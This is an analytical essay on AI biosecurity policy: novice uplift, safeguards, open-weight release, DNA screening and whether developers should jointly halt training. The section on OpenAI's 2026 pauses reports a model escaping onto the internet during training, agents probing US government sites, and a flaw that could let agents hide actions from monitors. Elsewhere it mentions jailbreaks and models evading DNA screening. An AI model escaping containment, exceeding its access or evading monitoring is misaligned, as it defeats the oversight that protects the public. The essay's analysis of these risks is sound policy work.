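The argument for treating the novice tier as a problem of access depends on most novices being unable to get unguarded help, which stops being true once a good enough open-weight model is available. In the earlier example, which used invented figures, an unguarded closed model raised an attacker's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.5%, and safeguards let through five of the 100 people who tried each year. Suppose there is also an open-weight model that raises the chance to 0.4%, and that in the next generation closed models raise it to 2% and open-weight models to 1.5%. The table shows the successes that AI adds each year.

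| | Closed models only | Open-weight models close behind |
|---|---|---|
| Current models, no safeguards on closed ones | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Current models, safeguards on closed ones | 0.02 | 0.305 |
| Next generation, safeguards on closed ones | 0.095 | 1.425 |

If only closed models are available, the safeguards prevent 95% of the added attacks. If an open-weight model is nearly as capable, they prevent only about a quarter, because the 95 people they stop can use the open-weight model instead. The safeguards can then prevent only the attacks that the best closed model would add beyond those the best open one makes possible.

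This is too pessimistic if many would-be attackers never switch to an unmonitored model. Not everyone with bad intentions looks for one, since someone asked Gemini, which Google monitors, for a complete guide to making weaponised agents. If half of the people stopped by the safeguards gave up, current models would add about 0.16 successes a year instead of 0.305. Developers of closed models also shouldn't loosen their safeguards just because a weaker model is available elsewhere, since the newest models can help attackers most.

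A halt that bound every developer, including those that publish their weights, would keep the figure at 0.305 instead of letting it rise to 1.425, a much larger benefit than in the example with only closed models. But it could not bring the figure below 0.305, because people would already have the weights. They could also keep improving them with further training and better software. If a halt bound only the companies with closed models, open-weight developers could at least catch up with the halted frontier, though having no newer model to learn from might slow them down.

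The blogger Sophie points out in *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* that the leading open-weight models now come from China, while Western companies mostly keep their best models closed. She thinks the United States should intervene only if it concludes, after standardised tests, that the models pose an unacceptable risk. A safeguard requirement or training halt that applied only to American companies would not cover the leading open-weight developers.

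Developers could also keep training models but stop publishing the weights of those above a certain capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiered release, in which developers open models when they can do so safely and defer release when they can't. The forum post *When is it important that open weight models aren't released* estimates that releasing models capable enough to help with biological attacks would do $100 billion to $1 trillion of expected damage a year, or about 100,000 expected deaths a year at its valuation of $1 million to $10 million per life. The estimate rests more on judgement than on data, and the author considers such releases harmful overall only if they don't also help with larger problems later.

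Deferring the release of weights would prevent most of the harm from novices that a halt could prevent, and the public could still use better models through guarded services. Either measure would have to come before a capable model's weights are published, because the only defences left after that are those that act on materials and outbreaks.

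## What a training halt would add

A training halt keeps a more capable model from existing, so nobody can jailbreak it, steal it or publish its weights. No deployment safeguard can do that. Its value depends on what starts the halt, what it covers and what ends it.

### Trigger, scope and exit

Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, thinks voluntary safeguards are not enough. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. A halt at the novice tier could have one of three triggers, which would have gone off at very different times:

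- A developer can no longer rule out that its model gives novices meaningful help. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.
- A developer concludes that its model does give such help. Anthropic reached this point in September 2026 with Mythos 5.1.
- A model reaches the tier and the developer can't protect it well enough. Anthropic's rules contained a trigger like this until February 2026, but Anthropic judged that it had met its own security standard, so it never had to stop.

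The terms of a halt have to specify which kinds of training stop. Anthropic's six-week delay applied to pretraining, while OpenAI's two-week pause in August applied to reinforcement learning. If a halt covered only pretraining, developers could still use reinforcement learning to make an existing model much better at laboratory problems. But a halt on all training would go too far, because it would also stop developers from training models to refuse dangerous requests. In September, OpenAI stopped both training and evaluating its most capable models, which is reasonable for 11 days but would be a bad idea for a year. A sensible halt would forbid training that makes a model more capable than the best existing one, but allow safety training and testing.

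The condition for ending a halt is the hardest part to write. A model that helps novices today will still help them next year, so a halt that lasted until the ability went away would never end. The halt has to end on a set date or once the protections around the model are adequate.

Two people who both support "a halt at the novice tier" may want very different things, depending on when they think it should end. If the halt ends when safeguards are good enough, it might never take effect. Anthropic said in February that it had known of no public universal jailbreak for at least six months, so it could argue that it already met the condition. If the halt ends when governments have built defences outside AI, such as checks on DNA orders, it could last for years.

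### A halt acts on the next model

Developers learn whether a model helps novices by testing it after they have built it. If Anthropic had halted training when it reached its conclusion about Mythos 5.1, the model would have remained just as dangerous, and limits on access would still have been needed to protect the public from it.

A halt can prevent only the extra help that the next models would have given to people who got past the safeguards. This is why, in the earlier example with invented numbers, a halt prevented far fewer attacks than good safeguards did. The value of a halt therefore depends heavily on how much more the next models would help. SecureBio found little difference between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. If the next few models are like that, a halt of several months would prevent almost nothing. If a halt stopped a jump like the one between 2023 and 2026, it could prevent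 a lot.

Testing during training could give an earlier warning, and OpenAI already runs biology tests at that stage. The developer could then stop training partway and be left with a weaker model. However, the tests quick enough to use during training are mostly written ones, so the developer would nearly always be halting because it "cannot rule out" the dangerous capability.

### Does anyone argue for this?

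Published arguments for halting training because a model can help novices make known biological weapons are hard to find. Most people who write about AI and biological weapons propose other measures. Hindustan Times suggests slower releases. Steph Guerra told RAND that the goal is "managed access and not blanket prohibitions". Bill Gates, who worries most about open models, called in a London speech for binding safety standards and better outbreak monitoring, according to the Israeli news site ynet (in Hebrew).

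*AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* comes closest to a biological case for slowing down. The essay argues that speeding up AI is a bad way to reduce biological risk because, if AI develops slowly, it will increase the danger well before it can prevent the worst pandemics. The essay is mainly about weapons that could kill everyone, which nobody yet knows how to make, so it is more relevant to the expert tier than to novices and known agents.

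Even if the essay is right, developers should not necessarily stop training. If the danger rises and then falls as AI improves, a halt partway through could leave the world at a point where attackers have AI's help but defenders don't yet have a cure. A halt makes sense if the peak danger is still some way off, or if other defences improve in the meantime.

The following case for a halt is therefore reconstructed from points that people have mostly made in support of other measures.

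### A failure that nobody notices

Computer records usually reveal failed safeguards against hacking sooner or later, but a biological safeguard could fail without any sign until people fall ill. Coller makes this point about AI-designed pathogens in *We Aren’t Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, and adds that a proposed American law on DNA orders "would have to fail only once".

A year without an attack is weak evidence that safeguards work, because such a year is likely even if they fail completely. In the earlier example, AI added 0.4 successful attacks a year when everyone could get unguarded help. At that rate, the chance of a year with no such attack is about 67%, and the chance of two in a row is about 45%. With good safeguards, the chance of a year with none is 98%. It seems reckless to build a more dangerous model behind a safeguard whose failure might be discovered only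 through an outbreak.

Developers can test the safeguards before an attack, though, by paying people to try to break them and counting how often they succeed. This testing missed the contractors' chats that Anthropic left unfiltered for nearly a year, but it still gives a much earlier warning than an outbreak would.

The bigger problem is that the argument applies equally to the model already on sale. If nobody can trust the safeguards, the obvious response is to withdraw that model from the public, which a halt would not do. A halt would only stop an unnoticed safeguard failure from getting worse with each new model.

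### Testing that can't keep up

Experts who met in June 2025 thought that testing lagged behind the models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026). By the time the results of Active Site's trial came out, for example, newer models had overtaken the ones it tested. Hindustan Times reported in May that a follow-up trial was due later in the year, and expected models to have improved again by the time its results were published.

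A developer could therefore train a model that reaches the expert tier before anyone knows how much its predecessor helped novices. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) quotes the biosecurity researcher Jassi Pannu as saying "we don't do a good job of predicting AI capability trends". She was discussing restrictions on biological data, but the remark applies here too. On this view, the reason to halt training at the novice tier is that developers might otherwise reach the expert tier without noticing.

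This is probably the best argument for a halt, but the record so far gives it little support. OpenAI first rated a model High in biology in July 2025 and had not announced a Critical one by the end of November 2026. A halt in July 2025 would have given up 16 months of progress in every field to prevent a model from reaching Critical, which by OpenAI's account did not happen. In Anthropic's tests, PhD-level biologists who used its models did not produce a fully workable plan. These are mostly the companies' own judgements, and Anthropic reworded its expert threshold in May, so some suspicion is reasonable.

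Developers could also finish the new model and hold it back until testers have studied it. A halt would leave testers with no new model to study, but someone could steal a finished model while it is being held back.

A halt meant to let testing catch up would have to be fairly long. Active Site's volunteers spent eight weeks in the laboratory, and the results came out six months later. Anthropic's six-week delay was shorter than the laboratory work alone.

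Some tests will not happen, no matter how long developers wait. According to Hindustan Times, making the components of a biological weapon to demonstrate uplift would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. A Microsoft team designed 76,000 altered DNA sequences to study whether screening would catch them, but never made any, having been warned that doing so might look like developing bioweapons.

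### Slowing the models that follow

Open-weight models trail the leading closed models by between four months and a year, and nobody can enforce safeguards on them after release. If the leading developers stopped training, those behind them would have no newer models to copy or learn from, so novices would wait longer for an unguarded model better than today's best. This may be the most attractive feature of a halt for people who think novices will get help mainly from open-weight models.

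A training halt would not stop open-weight developers from catching up to the models the leaders had when they stopped. The leaders have already shown that models of that ability are possible, and they sell access to them. A halt would delay only more capable models.

A researcher who works on AI and virus evolution argues in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, that slowing the leading models might hold back hacking but probably not biological threats. The most important AI tools for designing biological molecules are specialised models, which cost far less to make and would be harder to slow down. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, judged 13 tools high-risk, eight of them open-source.

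This objection is strong for AI that helps experts but weaker for AI that helps novices. A training halt on the leading chatbots would cover the kind of model that helps novices but miss much of what experts use.

### What the time would buy

The last argument for a halt is that governments and companies could use the time to build other defences. RAND's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* (August 18, 2026) describes what these might be. The strategy aims to prevent disasters at least ten times the scale of the Covid pandemic, which killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count. Guerra, its lead author, cites the 1918 influenza, which killed an estimated 50 to 100 million, as evidence that a disaster of that scale is plausible.

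The strategy has nine measures, which Guerra sorts into four lines of defence:

- managing access to information, through model safeguards and vetted access;
- keeping attackers from getting materials, above all DNA and RNA made to order;
- detecting misuse early through monitoring;
- responding quickly to an attack and working out who was behind it, which could also deter people from trying.

Each line of defense can fail, so the idea is to put obstacles along the whole route to an attack. Guerra told RAND that model safeguards might stop a lone attacker but would not, by themselves, slow down a sophisticated state. Early detection and the threat of being identified might slow such a state down.

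The threat of retaliation can deter a government, but not someone who plans to die in an attack. Safeguards and control of materials are the defences most likely to stop a novice, while detection and response would limit the damage if those failed. Gates wants health agencies to test air, sewage and blood for unusual outbreaks, according to ynet. Coller wants a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the programme that had Covid vaccines ready within a year, because the current international goal of a vaccine within 100 days may be too slow for an engineered pathogen.

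Guerra (2026) argues in *Newly created viruses are a warning* that the world still has a window to build these defences before the danger is undeniable. She told Axios that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". She doesn't say that developers must stop training to keep the window open.

### The rules on DNA orders

DNA screening is the most developed of these defences. Companies that make DNA to order compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and check who the customer is. The War on the Rocks article calls this the clearest point to intervene, because most of the other supplies needed to make a virus are in routine use worldwide. Screening also works whichever AI model the customer used, including one with no safeguards.

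Until recently, screening of DNA orders was voluntary in the United States. Gammack, who heads a DNA company, explains in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that this was unstable because screening delays orders and sometimes means turning customers away, so a company that skips it may win the business.

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the policy takes full effect in October 2027. The suppliers must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked, verify their customers and report suspicious orders. New machines must refuse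 any job that the software has not approved. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years.

The policy's main weakness is that it does not bind private companies, private laboratories or individuals, and a novice planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal grant. Suppliers may decide to screen everyone, but NTI points out that they are not required to. A future president could also revise the policy.

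Scientists gave the new US rules on synthetic DNA qualified support. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (in Chinese), relays a *Science* report in which Kevin Esvelt says the policy will make DNA harder to misuse, though he finds some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worries about equipment already in use and about routes that don't depend on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy doubts that NIST will get enough money to do the work in time.

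Congress could extend the rules to everyone. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), which Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January, would direct the Commerce Department to regulate the industry, and the House has its own bill. Both bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them before its term ends in January 2027. NTI wants the next Congress to combine them early in its term and give the department a year to write the rules. California has considered similar requirements.

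Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes screening efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt American standards to keep selling to American customers. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) warns that differences between countries grow over time, and recommends letting poorer countries and smaller companies join in stages.

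### Do these defences need a halt?

Governments can build these defences while AI companies keep training. The obstacles are mostly money and politics. The White House published its DNA policy 15 months after its own deadline, and NIST's duties depend on funding that it may not get. Stopping work at OpenAI would not have fixed either problem. It might have made them worse, because worry about AI is one of the main reasons these defences have politicians' attention.

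A halt could still help if AI improves faster than the defences do, but the defences are arriving slowly. A halt that began now would have to last about ten months for the federal rules to take full effect, and until 2028 at the earliest for rules to cover the whole American market, on NTI's timetable. The biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to catch dangerous orders in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). A halt that waited for that could last four years. The longest comparable delay so far is Anthropic's six weeks.

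The better argument for a halt is that more capable models could weaken screening. Gammack says most screening systems look for resemblance to known threats, and AI may help people redesign sequences so that they no longer look dangerous. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 70% on a test of evading such checks, though its predecessor scored slightly higher. A halt would give developers of screening software time to catch up.

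This worry is smaller for novices. Screening works best on known agents, whose sequences are already in the databases, and novices lack the skills to disguise one, though a model might do it for them. That possibility is a good reason to keep this ability out of public models, but a less convincing reason to stop training altogether. OpenAI's classifiers blocked every request for this kind of help in SecureBio's tests.

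### What a halt would delay

New models are becoming useful in medicine. In August, Axios reported that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 different targets, an important step in developing drugs. Some of the work lost to a halt would be defensive. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) recommends using AI for diagnostics, finding treatments, tracing an attack to its source and improving DNA screening.

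The loss is easy to exaggerate, though. If specialised models are the most important tools for designing drugs, as the War on the Rocks article says, a halt on general models would leave much of that research alone, but it would be less useful too. Most biologists also don't get help from the best models now, because Anthropic sends most of the public's biology questions to an older model. Scientists with vetted access would lose the most.

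Delaying even a small medical benefit could cost more lives than a halt saves. In the earlier example, where a successful attack killed a million people, a halt on top of good safeguards prevented 75,000 expected deaths a year. About 60 million people die each year, so a delay to advances that would have prevented one death in 800 would cancel that out. The 75,000 is invented, and drugs take years to reach patients whether or not training stops. But anyone who defends a halt by counting expected deaths also has to count the deaths from delayed medical advances.

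Nobody seems to have measured how much safety research a halt would prevent. Some research needs the newest models. A stronger model may be better at telling an honest biologist from a dishonest one, and it may have new weaknesses that researchers can find only by testing it. Anthropic also used one of its recent models to review the contractors' chats.

Much of the work that protects against novices doesn't require newer models. Anthropic's latest classifier system, for instance, needs only a small model and a very light probe. Staff who would have been training a new model could work on preventing jailbreaks and securing weights instead, which was the purpose of Anthropic's delay. A halt of a few months that still allowed testing might therefore produce more safety work than it prevented. A halt of several years probably wouldn't, because researchers would run out of new things to learn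 from the same models.

### A closed model with an open one close behind

Suppose a company finds that its closed model has passed the novice tier. Its classifiers are strong, and it has vetted the few people who can use the model without them. An open-weight model of similar ability will probably appear within four months to a year. Mythos 5.1 is in a similar position. The table shows what each measure would do.

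| Measure | Until the open-weight model appears | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on the closed model | Most novices can't get prolonged help | Novices can switch to the open-weight model |
| The company also halts its own training | No change | The open-weight model appears anyway, but better ones may take longer |
| Every developer halts training | No change | The open-weight model appears late if its training is unfinished, and on time if it is finished |
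| Developers withhold the weights of models this capable | No change | Novices don't get the weights unless someone steals or leaks them |
| Suppliers screen all DNA orders | Some routes to a weapon are harder | The same routes are still harder |

In the first few months, a halt would not further reduce novices' access, because the safeguards already limit it. A halt by the company alone would also do little later, because the open-weight developer can give novices the same help once it matches a model that already exists.

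A halt that bound everyone would be more useful. If the open-weight model were due in June 2027, a ten-month halt would push it back to April 2028, after the federal DNA rules had taken full effect. But those rules don't cover private buyers, so the delay would help much more if Congress used it to pass a law covering the whole market.

Withholding the weights would reduce the risk from novices nearly as much as a halt would, while giving up much less, and it would work even after training had finished. A halt would be clearly better only if developers could not keep a finished model secure, or if the next model were likely to reach the expert tier before anyone could test it.

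## Whether a halt would hold against competitors

A halt that bound every developer would keep better models from novices for much longer than a halt by one company. No group of rival AI companies appears to have tried a joint halt. The nearest evidence comes from Anthropic, which promised to halt on its own and then withdrew the promise, and from OpenAI, which stopped parts of its work for up to a few weeks at a time in 2026.

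### What one company's halt can buy

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, its main argument was that the danger from AI depends on what all the leading developers do, so if one careful company stops to build protections while the others carry on, the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic also thinks a company that falls behind loses its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit".

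A company that halts alone can delay the next generation of models by about the length of its lead, even if it stops for much longer. If the leading company is three months ahead and halts for a year, the next generation arrives about three months late, because the second company builds it. If the second company halts instead, the next generation isn't late at all. The leader's halt could cause a somewhat longer delay, since followers learn from the leader's products and would have fewer new ones to learn from.

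Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The pauses companies have made would fit within a three-month lead. A two-week pause would use up about 15% of it, and Anthropic's six-week delay nearly half. Halts long enough for other defences to arrive would outlast the lead. For example, waiting ten months for the federal rules on DNA orders to take full effect would leave the company seven months behind.

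Anthropic's current commitments to delay a model follow the same logic, but they don't apply to a model that is dangerous only because it helps novices.

### Anthropic's other reasons

Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would produce evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology the evidence stayed ambiguous, even after Active Site's trial, which Anthropic supported. A company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking its rivals to stop.

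Anthropic also feared that a single company could not achieve the next level of protection. RAND describes its highest security level, SL5, as "currently not possible" and expects that reaching it would take help from national security agencies. Under the old rules, Anthropic would have had to stop for an unknown length of time if a model needed protection the company could not build.

Promising to halt if a model crossed a threshold gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that one had. An analysis by Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, published by GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), lists this among the company's justifications. If declaring a threshold crossed can halt the business, the people who judge the tests are under pressure to find that the model falls just short. The public then gets a misleading picture of the risk, which is worse than having no promise if outsiders rely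 on the company's own findings.

These arguments are good for the higher tiers but weaker for the novice tier. Anthropic says it put its novice-tier protections in place on its own, at reasonable cost, and that the old policy pushed it to build them. The promise to pause seems to have worked there mainly as a threat, because Anthropic built classifiers and never had to pause. It could have kept the promise for novice uplift and dropped it only for the tiers where it saw no way to comply.

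A defender could reply that even this narrower promise might go wrong. If a jailbreak spread and Anthropic could not block it for months, the company would have to stop training while novices got similar help from an open-weight model. That is a fair objection to an unconditional promise. An exception for help that is already freely available would easily answer it, but it would also let every company wait for another to go first.

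### The dispute over the change

Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new policy, mainly because they worried that dropping the promise to pause made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Breaking that public promise would have brought scrutiny and perhaps regulation, while a report that admits high risk and explains why the company went ahead will not get the same reaction. A pause would also have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have moved others to act.

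They also worried that Anthropic had lost some people's trust by letting them believe the promise was binding. Another worry was that some of the eleven other companies with similar frameworks, many modelled on Anthropic's, might now weaken theirs without offering anything in return.

The promise always had an exception. The 2023 policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception. It let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer had passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent measures. In that case, Anthropic promised to press the US government for regulation.

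Since Anthropic could already have used this exception, critics can reasonably ask why it needed to drop the promise. Researchers at GovAI considered three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, which would have meant falling behind. It could have kept the promise and used the exception when the time came, which would have tempted it to argue that its own models added little risk. Or it could drop the promise, explain why, and publish more about its risks. The researchers preferred the third option because they thought honesty about constraints was better than a commitment nobody would keep. They had also doubted all along that Anthropic would pause.

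Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, takes a similar view and thinks sufficient regulation is unlikely for now. Williams and Freund argue that if no developer can safely stop alone, Anthropic's own reasoning supports regulation that binds all developers, and they think the company has done less to get such rules than that reasoning warrants. They also think it could have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as a minimum level of spending on safety.

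The critics are right that the old promise had some effect, since Anthropic credits the policy with producing its classifiers. But the promise mattered because Anthropic could meet its conditions. It is unclear whether the company would have stopped for long if it had failed to meet them, but its decision to remove the promise before that happened suggests it would not have.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

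OpenAI paused some of its work in August and September, and these pauses are the nearest cases so far to a real training halt. The pauses followed the July break-in at Hugging Face, the discovery that Astra might have Critical hacking abilities, and a model's escape onto the internet during training. None of these events involved biology.

| What stopped | For how long | What OpenAI did meanwhile |
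|---|---|---|
| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or reach the internet, after the Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI soon restored a limited way to run code, then cleared the other jobs one by one | Isolated risky jobs from the internet and from each other |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Attacked its own research systems to find weak points, and extended its monitoring |
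| The largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until August 28 | Trained and tested smaller models to see how they behaved |
| Astra jobs that did not meet stricter security rules, from August 7 | Until each job met the rules | Moved safety and alignment work to the new systems first |
| Training and internal use of frontier models, after the September 20 escape | 11 days | Set teams of AI agents to break out of its research systems, then repaired the flaws |

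Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the August pause as the first time the company had stopped parts of its development over safety. Other training, including smaller runs, continued throughout. The September pause was broader. Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) reports that the company announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. In a later account, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), OpenAI said the pause began on September 20 because of the escape.

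OpenAI has not published how much the pauses cost. It said in August that meeting the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. In September it also used a vast amount of computing power, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*, on the agents that searched for weaknesses. Those agents found flaws in almost every service that still connected its research systems to the outside. The company also held back one finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

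Even so, OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17. It evidently stayed competitive through pauses of this length, which is good evidence that a company can withstand a short stop but poor evidence about a year-long halt.

### What self-imposed pauses leave out

OpenAI chose when each pause started, what it covered and when it ended. It resumed training on October 1, but news outlets reported this on October 23, when OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* came out. If that was the first announcement, outsiders did not know for 22 days whether the most capable models were in training. Such a delay matters little when a company pauses for its own reasons, but it would make a pact between rivals fail, because each would have to assume that the others might already have restarted.

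No one independent confirmed that OpenAI had fixed its problems. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the safety groups METR and Redwood Research had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the groups it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

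OpenAI also decides when the restrictions end. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, and it will keep doing so until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the company did not explain what those improvements would look like.

A halt over novice uplift would be harder to start than these pauses were. OpenAI had victims, computer logs and a model that had plainly accessed systems it should not have, whereas a model that gives a novice good laboratory advice leaves no such evidence. OpenAI also had a strong interest in stopping, because its systems were failing and it was in the headlines. If a novice used a model to cause an outbreak, most of the harm would fall on other people, and perhaps no one would trace it to the company.

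A training halt over biological weapons risk would be harder to end than one over a flaw in a sandbox, the sealed environment in which a model runs, because engineers can fix the sandbox but not the model's knowledge of cell culture.

OpenAI's August pause did not lead its rivals to stop. The day after OpenAI announced it, Anthropic said its own guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios added that both companies were slowing some releases, but "neither is stopping". Anthropic's position was reasonable if its systems really were safer, since a company has no reason to copy a repair it doesn't need. Novice uplift is different because models of similar ability would probably help novices to a similar extent, whichever company made them.

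### What a joint halt would need

Which developers must join a halt depends on how long it lasts. A three-month halt could work if it bound only the companies within three months of the frontier, perhaps a handful in the United States. A ten-month halt would also have to bind most developers of open-weight models, because those models trail the frontier by four months to a year. Many of the best open-weight developers are in China. American companies could therefore agree on a short halt by themselves, but a long one would also need the Chinese government to take part.

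The companies in the agreement would need to settle on one test of how much a model helps novices, and on one baseline for comparison. Laboratory trials are slow, and trials the size of Active Site's are imprecise. Written tests measure the model's performance rather than the novice's.

Someone would then have to run the test on unreleased models with the classifiers switched off, as SecureBio did with GPT-6.2 Astra. No company will give a competitor a model without safeguards, so the tester would have to be a government institute or an independent group that every member trusts. This is probably the easiest condition to meet, because OpenAI and others already give outside testers some access before release.

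Confirming that training has stopped is harder. Pretraining a leading model takes a very large number of computers for weeks or months, so inspectors could look for it in records of chip and electricity use. Reinforcement learning is easier to hide because much of it consists of running the model to produce answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. If the halt still allowed safety training, inspectors would also have to know what each run was for. They would need access to code and training records, which are among the companies' most valuable secrets.

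Rivals would also need to agree on when to start again. Suppose three companies need two, five and ten months to build adequate protections. If each restarts when it is ready, the first gets eight more months of training than the last. If all wait for the slowest, the other two depend on work they do not control. A fixed date avoids both problems but ends the halt whether or not anyone is ready.

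To meet a condition based on safeguards, open-weight developers would have to agree to keep the weights of their most capable models private, which for some would mean giving up their current business.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes a requirement that could serve as an exit condition for a halt. Companies would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. Ideally these would be safety cases, the detailed arguments from evidence that engineers prepare in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still working towards this standard, but it now uses structured safety documents to decide whether its own training can go ahead. For a joint halt, someone outside the company would have to make that decision, and the documents would have to cover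 biological misuse as well as containment.

Competition law could be a further obstacle, since rivals that agree to hold back products may look like a cartel. A government could remove this problem by organising or approving the halt. It could also punish cheating, which companies can't easily do to each other.

### Why rivals can't easily share a "cannot rule out" threshold

Anthropic and OpenAI took precautions because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices make known biological weapons, and that was a good enough reason. The same test would be a poor trigger for a pact to halt training, because it depends on how sure each company is, and two honest companies can reach opposite conclusions from the same evidence.

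Two companies could both read Active Site's estimate correctly and reach different decisions about a halt. Its interval ran from a lower chance of success with AI than without it to a chance 2.62 times as high. A company that worries about a doubling can't rule it out from these figures, while a company that worries only about a tripling can. The first would have to stop training and the second would not, so the second would gain from having set a less strict standard.

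The chance of a halt also depends on how many companies must decide that one is needed. Suppose five companies each have an independent, even chance of deciding that they can't rule out meaningful help to novices. If one such decision is enough to halt everybody, the chance of a halt is about 97%. If all five have to agree, it is about 3%. Real companies would look at similar evidence and talk to the same experts, so their decisions would be less independent and the difference between the two rules would be smaller. The choice of rule would still matter more than most improvements to the test.

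A halt that began on this basis would be hard to end. Researchers could at least run a large trial while the models stayed the same. But the trial might well find a moderate effect with a wide uncertainty interval again, and the companies would have no better basis for a decision than before.

A fixed score on an agreed test would be cruder and much easier to share. Drink-driving laws similarly limit blood alcohol, which police can check at the roadside, even though some people drive dangerously below the limit. For novice uplift, the limit might be a model's score on troubleshooting questions with all its safeguards removed. The rule would have to state how to count refusals, because that choice alone determined whether GPT-6 Astra scored above or below OpenAI's own warning level.

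Such a limit could also have triggered a halt too early, in 2025, when models already outscored virologists but novices in the laboratory gained little from them. Companies would be tempted to train their models to do badly on the test. Evidence that a model helps novices, such as Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.1, would be a better reason to halt, but only if other companies accepted the judgement of the company that reported it.

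### Calls to slow down and what governments have agreed

By August 2026 the leading companies had signed a letter called Pacing the Frontier, according to Axios. In September, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to bring in outside evaluators too, ANI reported. These evaluators would help meet two conditions for a joint halt, because they could test unreleased models and might see whether training had stopped. On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord was voluntary, the Associated Press reported, so a company that broke it would face embarrassment but no penalty, much as Anthropic would have if it had broken its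 old promise.

Trump has firmly opposed a slowdown. Condon reported that Trump said in September the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China and intended to stay ahead.
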